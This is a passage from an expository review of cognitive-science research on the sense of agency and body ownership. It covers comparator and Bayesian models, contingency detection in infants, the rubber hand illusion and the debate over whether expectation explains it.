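Some findings seem to refute the comparison model. In an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod, people tried to draw a straight line on a screen without seeing their hand, while a computer bent the line to one side. They moved their hand at an angle to compensate, but did not notice the bias until it reached about 15 degrees. They felt normal agency over a movement that differed from the one they believed they were making. Carruthers replies that the model requires the brain to represent and compare the feedback,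 but doesn't require the person to be aware of it. These people must have represented the bias, or they could not have corrected for it. This is a fair answer, but if a bias large enough to redirect the hand leaves the sense of agency intact, the model has to specify how large an error must be to disrupt it.

People also report that their movements begin about 80 milliseconds before they actually do, which seems to leave no time for feedback to produce the sense of agency. Carruthers notes that people give these reports afterwards, when they can no longer tell whether that sense was there from the start or was added to the experience later.

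Two patients, I.W. and G.L., are harder for the comparator model to explain. Both lost their sense of touch and of limb position after a viral infection, yet both feel that they control their bodies. Carruthers replies that they watch their movements closely, so they still have visual feedback. G.L. did not normally watch the gestures she made while talking, and when she saw them on video, she said she had not felt in control of them at the time. The comparator model predicts this, but the evidence is one patient's recollection, and people with normal feeling may not feel much control over their gestures either.

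### Many weighted cues

The main alternative is the *multifactorial weighting model*, which Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen proposed in 2008. They argued that the comparator can explain neither the feeling of agency nor the judgement "I did that". On their account, the brain produces the feeling by weighing several indicators of agency, which can include the match between prediction and feedback. A further process then uses concepts and beliefs to turn the feeling into a judgement.

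An experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues shows why more cues may be necessary. Each participant looked in a mirror while someone standing behind them reached forward, so that the other person's arms appeared where the participant's own would be. Participants who heard the instructions for each movement in advance felt more control over those arms. But they had sent no command to the arms, so they had no efference copy from which to predict the movement.

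Carruthers concedes that the comparator model can handle such results only if it is adjusted case by case, which leaves several versions of it and no principled way to choose between them. He still prefers it, because it isn't clear what could count as evidence against the multifactorial model. If the weights can take any value in any experiment, the model will fit whatever people report. This objection holds only if nobody fixes the weights in advance. One might fix them by weighting each cue by its reliability, as in Oka and Isoda's Bayesian scheme. Evidence could then count against the model, which could still include the comparator as one source of evidence.

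### Moving a finger without the person

If a match between predicted and actual feedback produces the sense of agency, supplying the right feedback at the right time should be able to create it. Christensen and Grünbaum tried this with a mechanical hand that could lift a participant's finger. They wanted to study agency over the movement itself, which they call *narrow* agency, because most experiments deal with *broad* agency, which is over events such as a tone or a moving line.

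Nine participants had to lift their index finger at a green light and keep it still at a yellow one. Four lights in five were green, so people often moved by mistake at a yellow one. In half the trials, a device lifted the finger at about the moment when the participant would have lifted it. The researchers hoped that participants would sometimes mistake this for their own movement. Across 3,600 trials, participants claimed only 11 times to have moved at a yellow light when their muscles had been inactive, and they did so more often when the device had not lifted the finger. They more commonly denied a movement they had made.

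In the other experiment, 14 participants prepared to lift a finger, a thumb or both, and then received a go signal that changed the instruction in 40% of trials. A quarter of a second after the signal, the device lifted a finger or thumb, sometimes the one that the participant had prepared to move but then had to keep still. Participants almost never claimed this movement as their own.

Christensen and Grünbaum think the results favour a simpler *motor-signal model*, in which the command or its copy is enough to make me feel that I am moving. The comparison would then serve mainly to detect errors. They acknowledge that a failure to produce an illusion proves little, and that the device's timing may have been slightly off.

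The comparator model might predict their result, because someone who successfully keeps still may have sent no command, and so have no efference copy and no prediction for the device's movement to match. Carruthers describes this case, saying that when an outside force moves the body, there is either no prediction or a different one. The experiments count against the model only if the prediction remains after a plan is abandoned. This is possible if efference copies arise during preparation, but nobody measured whether the participants still had such a prediction when the finger moved.

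### Arms, balls and doorbells

The same movement of a finger can ring a doorbell or switch on a light, depending on the button. Christensen and Grünbaum doubt that a mechanism that predicts the feel of a moving finger from a motor command could also predict these effects. A driver who turns the key in a car expects the engine to start after a short delay because she knows something about cars. They mention brain-imaging work in which people seemed to acquire separate internal models for a computer mouse with rotated movement and one with altered speed. The brain can therefore extend its predictions to some tools, but a cursor follows the hand much more closely than an engine follows the turn of a key.

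Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the movement or its outcome matters more for the sense of agency. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*. In one, delaying the outcome lowered people's ratings of agency more sharply than delaying the sight of the movement. In another, players moved a cursor to hit falling targets, and the program sometimes disturbed the cursor or credited them with hits they had not made. Their ratings depended on how well the cursor followed their movements, regardless of how many targets they seemed to have hit.

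Charalampaki and colleagues compared the two more directly by asking 40 people to play a virtual game in which they swing a ball around a pole to hit a target. They threw with a lever that they could not see, and a screen showed the lever and the ball. They made two throws in a row. The screen showed one throw accurately, and for the other the program altered either the displayed movement or the flight of the ball. Participants then chose the throw over which they had felt more control and rated their confidence in the choice.

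On average, confidence tracked accuracy about equally well for movements and for outcomes. But people whose confidence tracked accuracy well in one condition were not especially likely to show the same in the other, and brain activity differed between the two. Charalampaki and colleagues cautiously take these results as a sign of distinct processes. The analysis that found no correlation between the conditions was exploratory and used a fairly small group, so the result may reflect noisy measurements.

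A forward model for the arm draws on years of practice. Someone pressing an unfamiliar button has no specific prediction for the comparator to check, but a few presses are often enough to find out whether the button controls a bell or a light.

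## Finding which events move together with one's own actions

Somebody can find out what an unfamiliar button does without predicting anything. They only need to keep track of how often a bell rings after a press and how often it rings without one. The difference is a common measure of contingency:

contingency = P(effect | action) − P(effect | no action)

The vertical bar means "given". If the bell rings after nine in ten presses and never otherwise, the contingency is 0.9. If it rings just as often without a press, the contingency is zero. A negative value also indicates a kind of control, in which the action prevents the effect, as when a button silences an alarm.

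*Baby steps* applies this measure to infants, with taking a step as the action and seeing a step on a screen as the effect. When the screen responded to the infants' own steps, the average was 0.59 and individual values ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, partly because infants sometimes looked away. When the screen showed a recording of another infant's legs, the average was 0.00. A mind can only count the events it notices, so it may experience a lower contingency than actually exists.

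### Two dots and five moves

Suppose you push a mouse left or right at random, once per tick of a clock, while two dots jump left or right on a screen. The mouse sometimes slips, so your dot matches your push with probability 0.9. A stranger moves the other dot, and their pushes are independent of yours, so it matches your push with probability 0.5. After five ticks, dot A has matched your pushes five times and dot B twice.

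The probability of this exact record depends on which dot is yours:

if A is yours: 0.9⁵ × 0.5⁵

if B is yours: 0.9² × 0.1³ × 0.5⁵

Dividing the upper line by the lower one gives 0.9³/0.1³ = 729. The evidence favours A by 729 to 1, so if you had no reason to prefer either dot beforehand, you can be 99.9% sure that A is yours. This ratio depends only on how many more matches A has than B, and each extra match multiplies it by nine.

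The evidence is much weaker if it's possible that neither dot is yours. A stranger's dot has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five random pushes. The odds that A is yours rather than a stranger's are then only 0.9⁵/0.5⁵, or about 19 to 1. Among a hundred strangers' dots, about three would match every push by luck.

Weak control also makes it slower to identify your dot. If your dot matched with probability 0.55, each extra match would multiply the odds by only 1.2. You would need 33 extra matches to reach 729 to 1, which would take about 660 ticks on average.

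The calculation assumes that your dot tends to go the way you push, which is already a crude forward model. A mind can avoid this assumption by comparing how often a dot goes right after a push to the right and after a push to the left. For a dot that moves in reverse, the difference would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and for a stranger's dot it would be about zero. A large difference, positive or negative, means the dot depends on the pushes, and the mind can later work out how. Some robots use similar statistics to find their own arms in a camera image.

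### Following and being followed

A high rate of matches doesn't prove control. Suppose you have been watching dot B and your hand has begun to follow it without your noticing. When B goes left, you push left, and the two agree nine times out of ten. Your record looks the same as it would if you controlled B, even though B's movements are causing yours. You could also get a high rate of matches if you happened to push back and forth in time with a dot that swings by itself.

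Deciding each push by a coin toss rules out both explanations. B can't influence the coin, so if you were only following B, the agreement will fall to about half. If it stays at nine in ten, your pushes must be affecting B. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the core computation behind the sense of agency as a form of causal inference.

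The coin doesn't help if B belongs to somebody who is copying you. Your pushes then do cause B's movements, through another person's eyes and hand. You can correctly conclude from the statistics that you influence B, but you can't tell from them that B isn't your dot. If the copier responded instantly and never made a mistake, you couldn't detect them from the match between pushes and dots.

Real copiers take time to respond. If you push at random and a copier is one tick behind, B will match your current push only half the time but your previous push every time. Random pushes make this delay easier to see, because if you keep pushing left for a minute, a late copier will seem to be on time. Real copiers also make mistakes, but these take longer to show up. A copier who slips once in ten moves has a 59% chance of matching all five of your pushes. You also need to know how often your own dot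 fails to follow your pushes, because if your mouse slips once in ten moves too, a prompt copier's dot will match them about as often as yours does.

Looking for correlation can also miss control. A person who holds a dot steady against a disturbance controls the dot, even though its movement hardly correlates with their hand's.

### What infants look at

Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, gave infants something like the two-dot problem. Each infant wore yellow booties and sat in front of two televisions for four minutes. One showed the infant's own legs live. The other showed an unrelated film of legs, usually the previous infant's, which kept the amount of kicking on the two screens similar overall.

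| Infants | Unrelated film | Own legs in direct view? | Share of looking time on the unrelated film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, aged 5 months | Another infant's legs | Yes | 65% |
| 20, aged 5 months | Another infant's legs | No | 66% |
| 20, aged 5 months | The infant's own legs, filmed earlier | No | 69% |
| 29, aged 3 months | Another infant's legs | No | 47% |

The five-month-olds could tell the live picture from the unrelated film, and they preferred the film. In two of the experiments a large bib hid their legs, so they couldn't have compared the screen with the sight of their own legs. When both screens showed the same infant, they also couldn't have relied on recognising their legs or clothes. They must have matched the live picture with information from inside the body. Bahrick and Watson count both motor commands and the feeling of movement as such information, so the experiments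 don't show which of them the infants used.

The three-month-olds differed in a way that their average doesn't show. Fourteen mostly watched their own live legs, twelve mostly watched the other infant's, and only three divided their time fairly evenly. Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants of this age are moving from an interest in themselves to an interest in others. They acknowledge that the split might also reflect a habit of looking to one side.

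They also don't show whether the infants recognized the legs in the live picture as their own. An infant could get bored with a picture that repeats every kick without knowing whose legs it shows.

### From perfect to imperfect contingency

Watson further explained the five-month-olds' preference by suggesting that perfect contingency could indicate oneself, and high but imperfect contingency somebody else. When infants kick, what they see of their legs perfectly matches what they feel. When they smile, their mother usually responds, but in her own way, perhaps by speaking or coming closer. Gergely and Watson (1999), in *Early social-emotional development*, developed the idea that infants' interest shifts from perfect to imperfect contingency. In Beier and Carey's (2013) summary of the proposal, infants prefer high but imperfect contingency from about four months, and this directs them towards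 social partners.

The television experiments don't test this directly, because the unrelated film wasn't contingent on the infant's kicks at all. A direct test would need something that responds to the infant often but not always. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* comes closer. It reports that six-month-olds distinguished between levels of contingency in their interactions with an adult and preferred the high level they experienced when the adult imitated them. The sample was small and mostly male.

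It can be hard to tell whether contingency seems perfect to an infant. *Self or (M)other* describes an experiment in which infants felt touches in time with touches they saw on an adult in a video, a kind of match that can make adults feel that a rubber hand is their own. The researchers thought the infants were responding to perfect contingency. They acknowledge that a person can't deliver touches in perfect time, so the infants might have been responding to the imperfect, social kind, but they reply that even nine-year-olds can perceive events 1.2 seconds apart as simultaneous. If infants also perceive events that far apart as simultaneous, someone who imitates them promptly should seem perfectly contingent too, and the proposed difference between self and other would disappear.

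In *Perceived self in infancy*, Rochat and Striano (2000) tested whether infants notice a delay by showing them their own legs on two screens, with one picture delayed by half a second to three seconds. They tested ten infants at each age from one to five months and found no preference for either screen at any age or delay. They concluded that infants mainly notice whether feeling a movement reliably predicts seeing one, even if they see it late.

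But infants may notice a difference without preferring either picture, and ten is a small group. *Body Perception in Newborns* cites earlier work in which three-month-olds did detect a three-second delay, and reports that newborns can tell synchronous stimulation from stimulation five seconds out of step. It remains unclear how late a copier would have to be for an infant to notice.

Infants seem to notice direction. Rochat and Striano describe experiments in which infants three months and older saw two live videos of their own legs. They looked longer at the one that swapped left and right, and kicked more while watching it. Both videos moved exactly when the infant did, so timing alone can't explain the preference.

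Counting how often effects follow actions misses such differences in form. Rochat and Striano also gave 18 two-month-olds a pacifier that made a sound whenever they pressed it hard enough. In one condition the pitch rose and fell with the pressure, and in the other it varied at random. Pressing produced sound equally reliably in both conditions, but the infants pressed more gently and hit the threshold exactly more often when the pitch followed the pressure. Newborns showed no such difference, though other studies have found that they can learn to suck in a particular rhythm to hear their mother's voice.

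### Kicking a mobile

Most research on whether infants notice the effects of their own actions has used the *mobile task*, which dates from the late 1960s. A ribbon ties an infant's arm or leg to a mobile above the crib, and researchers record whether the infant starts to move more, especially with that limb. In the best versions, infants in a control group see an equally active mobile that does not respond to their movements. Early studies reported that infants as young as two months noticed the connection.

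The effect has been difficult to reproduce in laboratories. According to *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, most of the earlier experiments took place in infants' homes. In one research group's laboratory experiment, 70% of the infants dropped out before the end, compared with 0–5% in similar tests at home. Another group kept 54 infants and excluded 153, many of whom cried, sucked their fingers, rolled over or became drowsy. These losses make it hard to know how typical the remaining infants were.

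A larger laboratory study, *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants*, had few dropouts but found only a weak effect. Infants aged four, six and eight months could move a cartoon face on a screen with one arm. Their overall activity did not differ significantly from that of infants who had no control over the face, although it rose faster. The infants with control moved the connected arm more than the other, but older infants were no better at this than younger ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

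The team then made the task easier for six-month-olds by replacing the distant screen with bracelets, worn by the infants, that flashed and beeped when one arm moved sharply. This time the infants with control moved more overall, most clearly in the second and third minutes, and moved the connected arm about a quarter more than the other arm. The analysis included 36 of the 60 infants recruited. The researchers tested the infants without control only after they had finished testing those with it, so the infants were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

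An infant can move the connected arm more without understanding that the arm caused anything. *Making the World Behave* describes simulations in which simple reinforcement produces the same behaviour. In one, Zaadnoordijk and colleagues' "babybot" just repeats movements that were followed by an effect. It has no forward model and never represents itself as a cause.

*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts the effects of its movements. The model controls four limbs through 600 muscle commands and keeps a table with an interest score for each limb at each level of activity. If it fails to predict the mobile's response, the score for the level of activity just tried rises to the maximum. If it predicts the response correctly, that score falls by a tenth of the maximum. The model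 then tries to move in whichever way has the highest score.

Like infants, the model learned to move the limb connected to the mobile more than the others, and it moved more overall when it controlled the mobile than when the researchers replayed the mobile's earlier movements. The model took more than a minute to identify the connected limb, whereas infants seem to do so within the first minute. When the researchers stopped the model from learning from its prediction errors, it no longer distinguished the connected limb from the others.

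Spisak and colleagues suggest that infants may also use prediction, though the babybot produces the basic behaviour without it. Disconnecting the mobile is a better test of whether infants predict, because an infant who expects a response might briefly move more when none comes. But only some studies find this burst in infants, and the babybot, which has no expectations, also produces it in some runs.

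The model also needed a moderate amount of random variation in its own movements. When the researchers removed almost all of it, the four limbs moved so similarly that the model could not find the connected one. Too much variation left the model with so little control over its limbs that it learned poorly. The coin tosses in the two-dot problem avoid this trade-off, because the choice of each push is random but the push itself is not.

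### Separating regularity from prediction error in adults

When a dot follows an adult's hand, its motion usually has a regular relation to the hand's movements and also produces little prediction error, so it's hard to tell which creates the sense of control. Wen and Haggard (2019) separated the two in *Prediction error and regularity detection underlie two dissociable mechanisms*. Participants moved a mouse while watching three dots and had to find the one they controlled. The other two replayed old recordings.

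The researchers disturbed this dot's movements in two ways. In one condition, they rotated the movements by a fixed angle so that, for example, a push straight up always sent the dot up and to the right. The dot no longer moved in the same direction as the hand, but its relation to the hand stayed regular. In the other condition, they blended the participant's movements with a recording of other movements, which made the relation less regular. They adjusted the disturbances until both made a simple reaching task equally difficult, which suggests that the prediction errors were about the same size.

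The rotation interfered much less with finding the right dot. Wen and Haggard conclude that people detect control partly by a mechanism like correlation, alongside any comparison of predicted and actual feedback. Participants may have reduced their errors by learning to predict the rotated dot as they explored, but to learn the rotation they would first have had to detect the regular relation between hand and dot.

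Some tasks of this kind also remove the clue that a person could get by holding still. In the version that *Developmental changes in action-outcome regularity perceptual sensitivity* gave to children aged 5 to 16, all three dots started, stopped and changed speed with the child's finger, so the children had to judge from the direction in which the dots moved.

Wen later proposed that people rely on errors when they already believe they are in control, and on regularities when they do not. In *Control over self and others' face*, Wen, Mei and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20 people who moved an animated face on a screen by moving their own. The animated face was either the participant's or the experimenter's, and it followed either the participant's movements alone or an average of both people's.

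Participants felt more control over the experimenter's face than over their own, even though the program reproduced their movements no more accurately on it. They also moved more, and in more varied ways, when the face was not theirs. This fits the proposal, because people expect to control their own face and so notice small delays and distortions, whereas with an unfamiliar face they have to experiment to find out what they can do. But people also know their own face unusually well, and this alone might make it easier to see when something is wrong with it.

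Takada, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual sensitivity, but not metacognitive monitoring, is shaped by increases and decreases*, looked for the same difference with a single dot. Participants moved the dot and judged whether their control over it had changed during the movement. The researchers expected them to detect losses of control through prediction errors and gains through new regularities. In two experiments, participants detected losses more accurately than gains, but how well their confidence tracked their accuracy did not differ between the two. Takada and colleagues suggest that separate processes detect losses and gains, while a shared process monitors how reliable the judgements are. A single process that responds more strongly to losses could also explain the difference in accuracy.

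## Matching the senses to decide which body is one's own

Even someone who keeps still can tell which of several hands on a table is theirs. If a fly lands on their hand, they see it land and feel it at the same moment and in the same place. If it lands on a neighbour's hand, they see it but feel nothing. A mind can use this agreement between sight, touch and *proprioception*, the sense of where one's limbs are, to identify its own body without sending any command to move.

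### The rubber hand illusion

In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen showed that agreement between sight and touch can mislead people about which hand is their own. Ten participants sat with their left arm hidden behind a screen and looked at a life-sized rubber arm on the table in front of them. The researchers stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two paintbrushes, matching the timing of the strokes as closely as they could. After ten minutes, participants reported that they had seemed to feel the brush they could see, not the one touching them, and eight of the ten spontaneously described the rubber hand as their own.

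A second experiment tested whether the illusion also changed where people felt their hand was. With their eyes closed, participants slid their right index finger along the underside of the table until it seemed level with the left one. After synchronous stroking, they stopped on average 23 mm closer to the rubber hand than before. The researchers stroked the two hands slightly out of time for a control group, who stopped 13 mm further away. The synchronous group reported the illusion for 42% of the stroking period and the control group for 7%.

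Researchers call the shift in felt position *proprioceptive drift* and often use it as an objective measure of the illusion. But *No causal link between changes in hand position sense* (Abdulkarim and Ehrsson, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants' hidden hands were moved mechanically, and concludes that changes in felt position do not cause the feeling of ownership. Drift alone is therefore weak evidence that someone feels a rubber hand is their own.

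Botvinick and Cohen concluded that a match between the senses can be enough for people to attribute a hand to themselves. They admitted that the rubber hand illusion doesn't explain why only some matches have this effect. For example, the sight and sound of someone else's drum also match, but people don't think the drum is part of their body.

### One cause or two?

In this experiment, the brain receives evidence from a seen touch and a felt touch. Both could come from a single event on one hand, or each could come from a separate event. On the Bayesian account, people feel that the rubber hand is theirs when their brain infers a single cause. The model in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference* suggests why the stroking matters. Sight and proprioception disagree about where the hand is, which is evidence for two causes, but well-timed touches are evidence for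 a single cause and can outweigh that disagreement.

Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, tested a version that deals only with timing. Let x be the interval that a person's brain measures between a seen tap and a felt one. If the taps have one cause, the true interval is zero, and x differs from zero only because the measurement is noisy, with a standard deviation of σ. If they have two causes, the true interval can also vary, with a standard deviation of σₛ. The probability of one cause is then

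P(one cause | x) = p × N(x; σ²) / [p × N(x; σ²) + (1 − p) × N(x; σ² + σₛ²)]

Here p is the probability, before any taps, that there is one cause, and N(x; v) is the height at x of a bell curve centred on zero with variance v. In the model, the answer is "yes, it felt like my hand" when the result is above one half.

When participants had a clear view, the values that best fitted their answers averaged 0.80 for p and 116 ms for σ. Chancel and colleagues set σₛ to 348 ms, the actual spread of the intervals in the experiment. With these values, a measured interval of 300 ms is about 6.4 times as likely under two causes as under one. But a p of 0.80 makes one cause 4 times as likely as two before the measurement, so the probability of one cause afterwards is 4/(4 + 6.4), or about 38%, and the model predicts a "no".

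If the person can't see well, σ rises to 178 ms. An interval of 300 ms is then only 1.4 times as likely under two causes as under one, because noise alone could easily have produced it. The probability of one cause rises to 74%, so the answer changes to "yes".

| Measured interval | Probability of one cause, clear view | Probability of one cause, poor view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 93% | 90% |
| 150 ms | 86% | 87% |
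| 300 ms | 38% | 74% |
| 500 ms | 0.3% | 28% |

The cut-off at which the model switches from "yes" to "no" moves from about 275 ms to about 417 ms. This shift is the model's most distinctive prediction, because a simpler mind might use the same cut-off however well it could see.

To test it, Chancel and colleagues had robots tap a rubber finger and the participant's hidden finger for 12 seconds at a time, either together or up to half a second apart. Participants wore augmented-reality glasses that could obscure the scene by randomly turning up to half the pixels white. Fifteen people each judged 252 times whether the rubber hand felt like their own. They said "yes" on 94% of trials when the taps coincided and on about 20% when the taps were half a second apart. When the rubber hand was tapped half a second late, "yes" answers rose from 10% with a clear view to 29% with half the pixels white.

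The Bayesian model fitted these answers slightly better than a model with a fixed cut-off, scoring 0.62 against 0.60 on a measure where 1 would be a perfect fit. Participants might have learned a separate cut-off for each level of noise, although Chancel and colleagues think this unlikely because they mixed the levels and gave no feedback. They had also turned away three of the 18 volunteers because they didn't experience the illusion strongly enough, so the percentages don't describe people in general.

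In another session, the same participants judged only whether the taps were simultaneous. When the researchers analysed the two tasks together, these answers fitted a lower starting probability of one cause (0.65) than the ownership judgements did (0.83). This would explain how people can notice that the taps are out of time and still feel that the hand is theirs. But the starting probability need not be a real belief about hands. Chancel and colleagues acknowledge that it could also reflect participants' ideas about what the experiment required.

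In *Causal Inference of Body Ownership in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Chancel, Iriye and Ehrsson (2022) fitted the same kind of model to the brain activity of 30 people during the illusion. They locate the inference in the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain.

### From a shared cause to "me" or "someone else"

The calculation above never mentions a self. It only tells the brain that a seen hand and a felt touch belong together, and this makes the hand "mine" because I feel touch only on my own body. Oka and Isoda, whose model combines several cues about each agent in view, put the self into the equation directly:

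P(self | X) = P(X | self) × P(self) / [P(X | self) × P(self) + P(X | other) × P(other)]

X stands for the evidence from three cues: appearance, contingency and perspective. Contingency here means that what one sees and feels arrives as one's own movements would predict. If the cues are independent of one another, the likelihood of all the evidence is the product

P(X | self) = P(X_app | self) × P(X_con | self) × P(X_per | self)

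and likewise for "other".

Suppose you see a figure on a shop's security monitor. You have no reason to expect yourself more than someone else, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The figure wears a coat like yours, which favours "self" by, say, 5 to 1. But the camera shows it from behind, a view you rarely have of yourself, which favours "other" by 10 to 1. The odds are now 2 to 1 that it is someone else. Then you raise an arm and the figure raises one too. If this is 20 times as likely when the figure is you, the odds become 10 to 1 that it is you.

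The model's only support so far is Oka and Isoda's simulation of neural activity. They set the "self or other" state by hand instead of calculating it from appearance, contingency or perspective, so the simulation does not test the model's central claim.

Experimenters could test one of the model's predictions in animals. If particular brain areas combine the three cues, silencing those areas should impair self-recognition in many situations, whereas silencing an area that handles only faces should impair it only where appearance matters.

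### Control without ownership, and ownership without control

In the original illusion, people come to feel that a hand they do not control is their own. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, added movement to test whether ownership and agency can each occur without the other. The participant's right hand lay inside a box, with a wooden hand in a matching glove on top. A thin rod joined the two index fingers, so the wooden finger moved whenever the hidden one did. The participant either tapped their finger or relaxed while the experimenter moved both fingers with the rod. The wooden hand either lay in line with the participant's arm or pointed the opposite way.

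The 32 participants rated statements about ownership and agency from −3, total disagreement, to +3, total agreement. The averages were:

| Who moved the fingers | Position of the wooden hand | Ownership | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | In line with the arm | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Participant | Turned around | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| Experimenter | In line with the arm | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| Experimenter | Turned around | −0.91 | −1.50 |

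Turning the hand around removed the sense of ownership but left the sense of agency almost intact. When the experimenter moved the hand, agency disappeared and ownership remained, much as in Gallagher's example of a person being pushed from behind. *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* reports the same pattern in a later experiment.

Ownership and agency still affect each other. People felt slightly more agency over a hand that felt like part of their body, and those who reported more ownership also tended to report more agency, but only in that condition. Kalckert and Ehrsson suggest that controlling one's body and controlling an outside object may involve different processes.

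In a separate experiment with 20 people, average ownership ratings fell from 1.63 to −0.99, and agency ratings from 2.44 to 0.66, when the wooden finger lagged about half a second behind the participant's. Kalckert and Ehrsson counted only ratings of at least 1 as agreement and concluded that the delay eliminated both ownership and agency. But the agency rating was still slightly positive, which may have been accurate. The experimenter moved the wooden finger by hand and timed it by the participant's taps, so the participant did have some influence over it.

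### Could expectation explain the illusion?

All these ratings depend on what people say they felt, and people can often guess what an experimenter hopes to hear. Psychologists call the cues that let them guess *demand characteristics*. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) argue that such cues may change what people feel as well as what they say. Under hypnosis, some people really feel what a suggestion describes, and the feeling seems to them to arise by itself. Lush and colleagues think that people can also produce such feelings without hypnosis, and that participants may create the feeling of owning a rubber hand because the procedure implies that they should have it.

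Researchers measured the hypnotisability of 353 people and gave them the rubber hand procedure. More hypnotisable people reported a stronger illusion after synchronous stroking, but hypnotisability accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the reports, and what people expected to feel accounted for about 6%. The researchers also tried to change expectations by telling one group that the illusion would occur when the strokes were out of time. Their measurements did not show that the instructions had changed expectations, so they could not test whether expectation causes the illusion.

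*What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020), a summary by the same research group at Sussex, extends the objection from questionnaires to proprioceptive drift. The evidence is weaker for drift, because hypnotisability accounted for only about 2% of its variation and there was no clear evidence that expectation affected it.

Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed the same data. Hypnotisable people had also given higher ratings after asynchronous stroking, which is supposed to produce no illusion. Once Ehrsson and colleagues subtracted the asynchronous ratings from the synchronous ones, hypnotisability no longer predicted the difference. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of participants reported the illusion after synchronous stroking. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability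 and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* adds that participants averaged only 1.6 out of 5 for hypnotisability, which makes vivid hallucinations unlikely for most of them.

The subtraction is a good reply to the claim that hypnotic ability causes the difference between synchronous and asynchronous stroking. People expected more from synchronous stroking even without instructions, but if they were turning this expectation into an experience, the most hypnotisable should have shown the largest difference. Ehrsson and colleagues also point out that telling people what to expect didn't change the illusion, but this argument is weaker because the instructions may not have changed what people expected.

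Participants may also report what they think the researchers want, which requires no hypnotic ability. This is a particular worry for the moving wooden hand, since anyone could guess that they should disown a hand that points the wrong way. Participants seem less likely to have guessed the effects of visual noise in Chancel and colleagues' experiment, but they could have produced those effects without guessing them if they missed the delays and answered as they thought they should for simultaneous taps.

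The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont distinguishes the claim that expectations influence the sense of ownership from the claim that the sense of ownership requires them. Expectations can strongly influence pain, for example, but few people conclude that pain requires them.

### Why control is not enough

Ma and Hommel proposed in 2015 that people perceive as their body whatever moves as they wish, which could include a cursor, a tool or a wooden hand. *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self* (2021) gives arguments against this view. When I move my eyes to the left, the whole scene shifts on my retina, so if control were sufficient, I would perceive everything I see as part of me. My mirror image also moves as I wish, yet I don't take it for a second body of mine.

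The article also describes an experiment by Liesner and colleagues in which people moved a cursor with a hidden hand. The cursor moved either in the same direction as the hand or in the opposite direction. Both cursors were equally predictable and people could control both perfectly, but they showed signs of ownership only over the one that moved with the hand.

On this argument, control lacks a signal that only one object in the world can produce. I can see a brush touch my hand, your hand or a table, but I feel the touch only when it is my hand. The article calls such signals *interoceptive*. Most researchers use that word for signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat and hunger, but here it includes touch and proprioception. These signals reliably show that my body is involved, but less reliably where. Vision is better at locating things, so the brain can assign a felt touch to the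 wrong hand, as happens in the rubber hand illusion.

An outside object can therefore seem to be mine only if what I see it do coincides with something I feel. According to the article, there is no known case in which sight and sound alone produced a comparable feeling of ownership. This is a reasonable challenge to the rival view, though someone may yet find one.

People who have lost touch and proprioception, like I.W. and G.L., are an important test of the idea that we identify our own body by matching the senses. Some describe their body as a tool for acting on the world, or remember feeling as if they were floating when their condition began. Others may come to rely on the unique way their arms look from their own viewpoint. The article allows for this substitute and suggests that a robot could also use another signal, provided only its own body could produce it.

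### The body that needs protecting

De Vignemont doubts that bodily sensations are sufficient either. After brain damage, some people insist that one of their hands is somebody else's, and a few of them can still feel touch and pain in the hand they disown. People can also feel where something touches a stick they are holding, and they control the stick well, but they rarely experience it as part of their body.

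Her explanation starts from the fact that a person can survive without a stick but not without a body. She proposes that the brain keeps a map of the body it has to protect, which she calls the *protective body schema*, and that we experience whatever this map includes as our own. On this view, the sense of ownership is a feeling that this body matters for one's own survival, so caring about a hand is part of feeling that it is ours rather than a result of it.

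This fits how people respond to threats. When someone threatens the rubber hand during the illusion, people's skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rises, and it rises more in those who report more ownership. Patients who disown a hand show no such rise when they see it threatened. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves, and one of them compared the body to a car that one can dent and repair. But the skin responses would look the same if people protected a hand because they already felt it was theirs, so they don't establish whether the protectiveness or the feeling of ownership comes first.

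Some patients react when they feel pain in a hand they disown, which seems to count against de Vignemont's view. She replies that they may want to stop the pain without wanting to protect the hand. The distinction makes sense, but it makes her view harder to test, because researchers would need to know why a patient reacted.

People also protect bodies that they don't feel are their own, as when a parent steps in front of a car to save a child. De Vignemont replies that people weigh beliefs, desires and moral considerations in such cases, whereas the protective schema guides more immediate defensive movements, such as backing away from a barking dog.

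She gives signals from the internal organs a smaller role than some theorists do. Hunger and thirst arise deep inside the body and carry no information about where it ends, so they are not ideal marks of the self, even though they help keep a person alive. Touch and pain on the skin arise at the body's boundary, where a creature has to distinguish its own body from whatever might injure it.

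## Holding a sensation steady by feedback control

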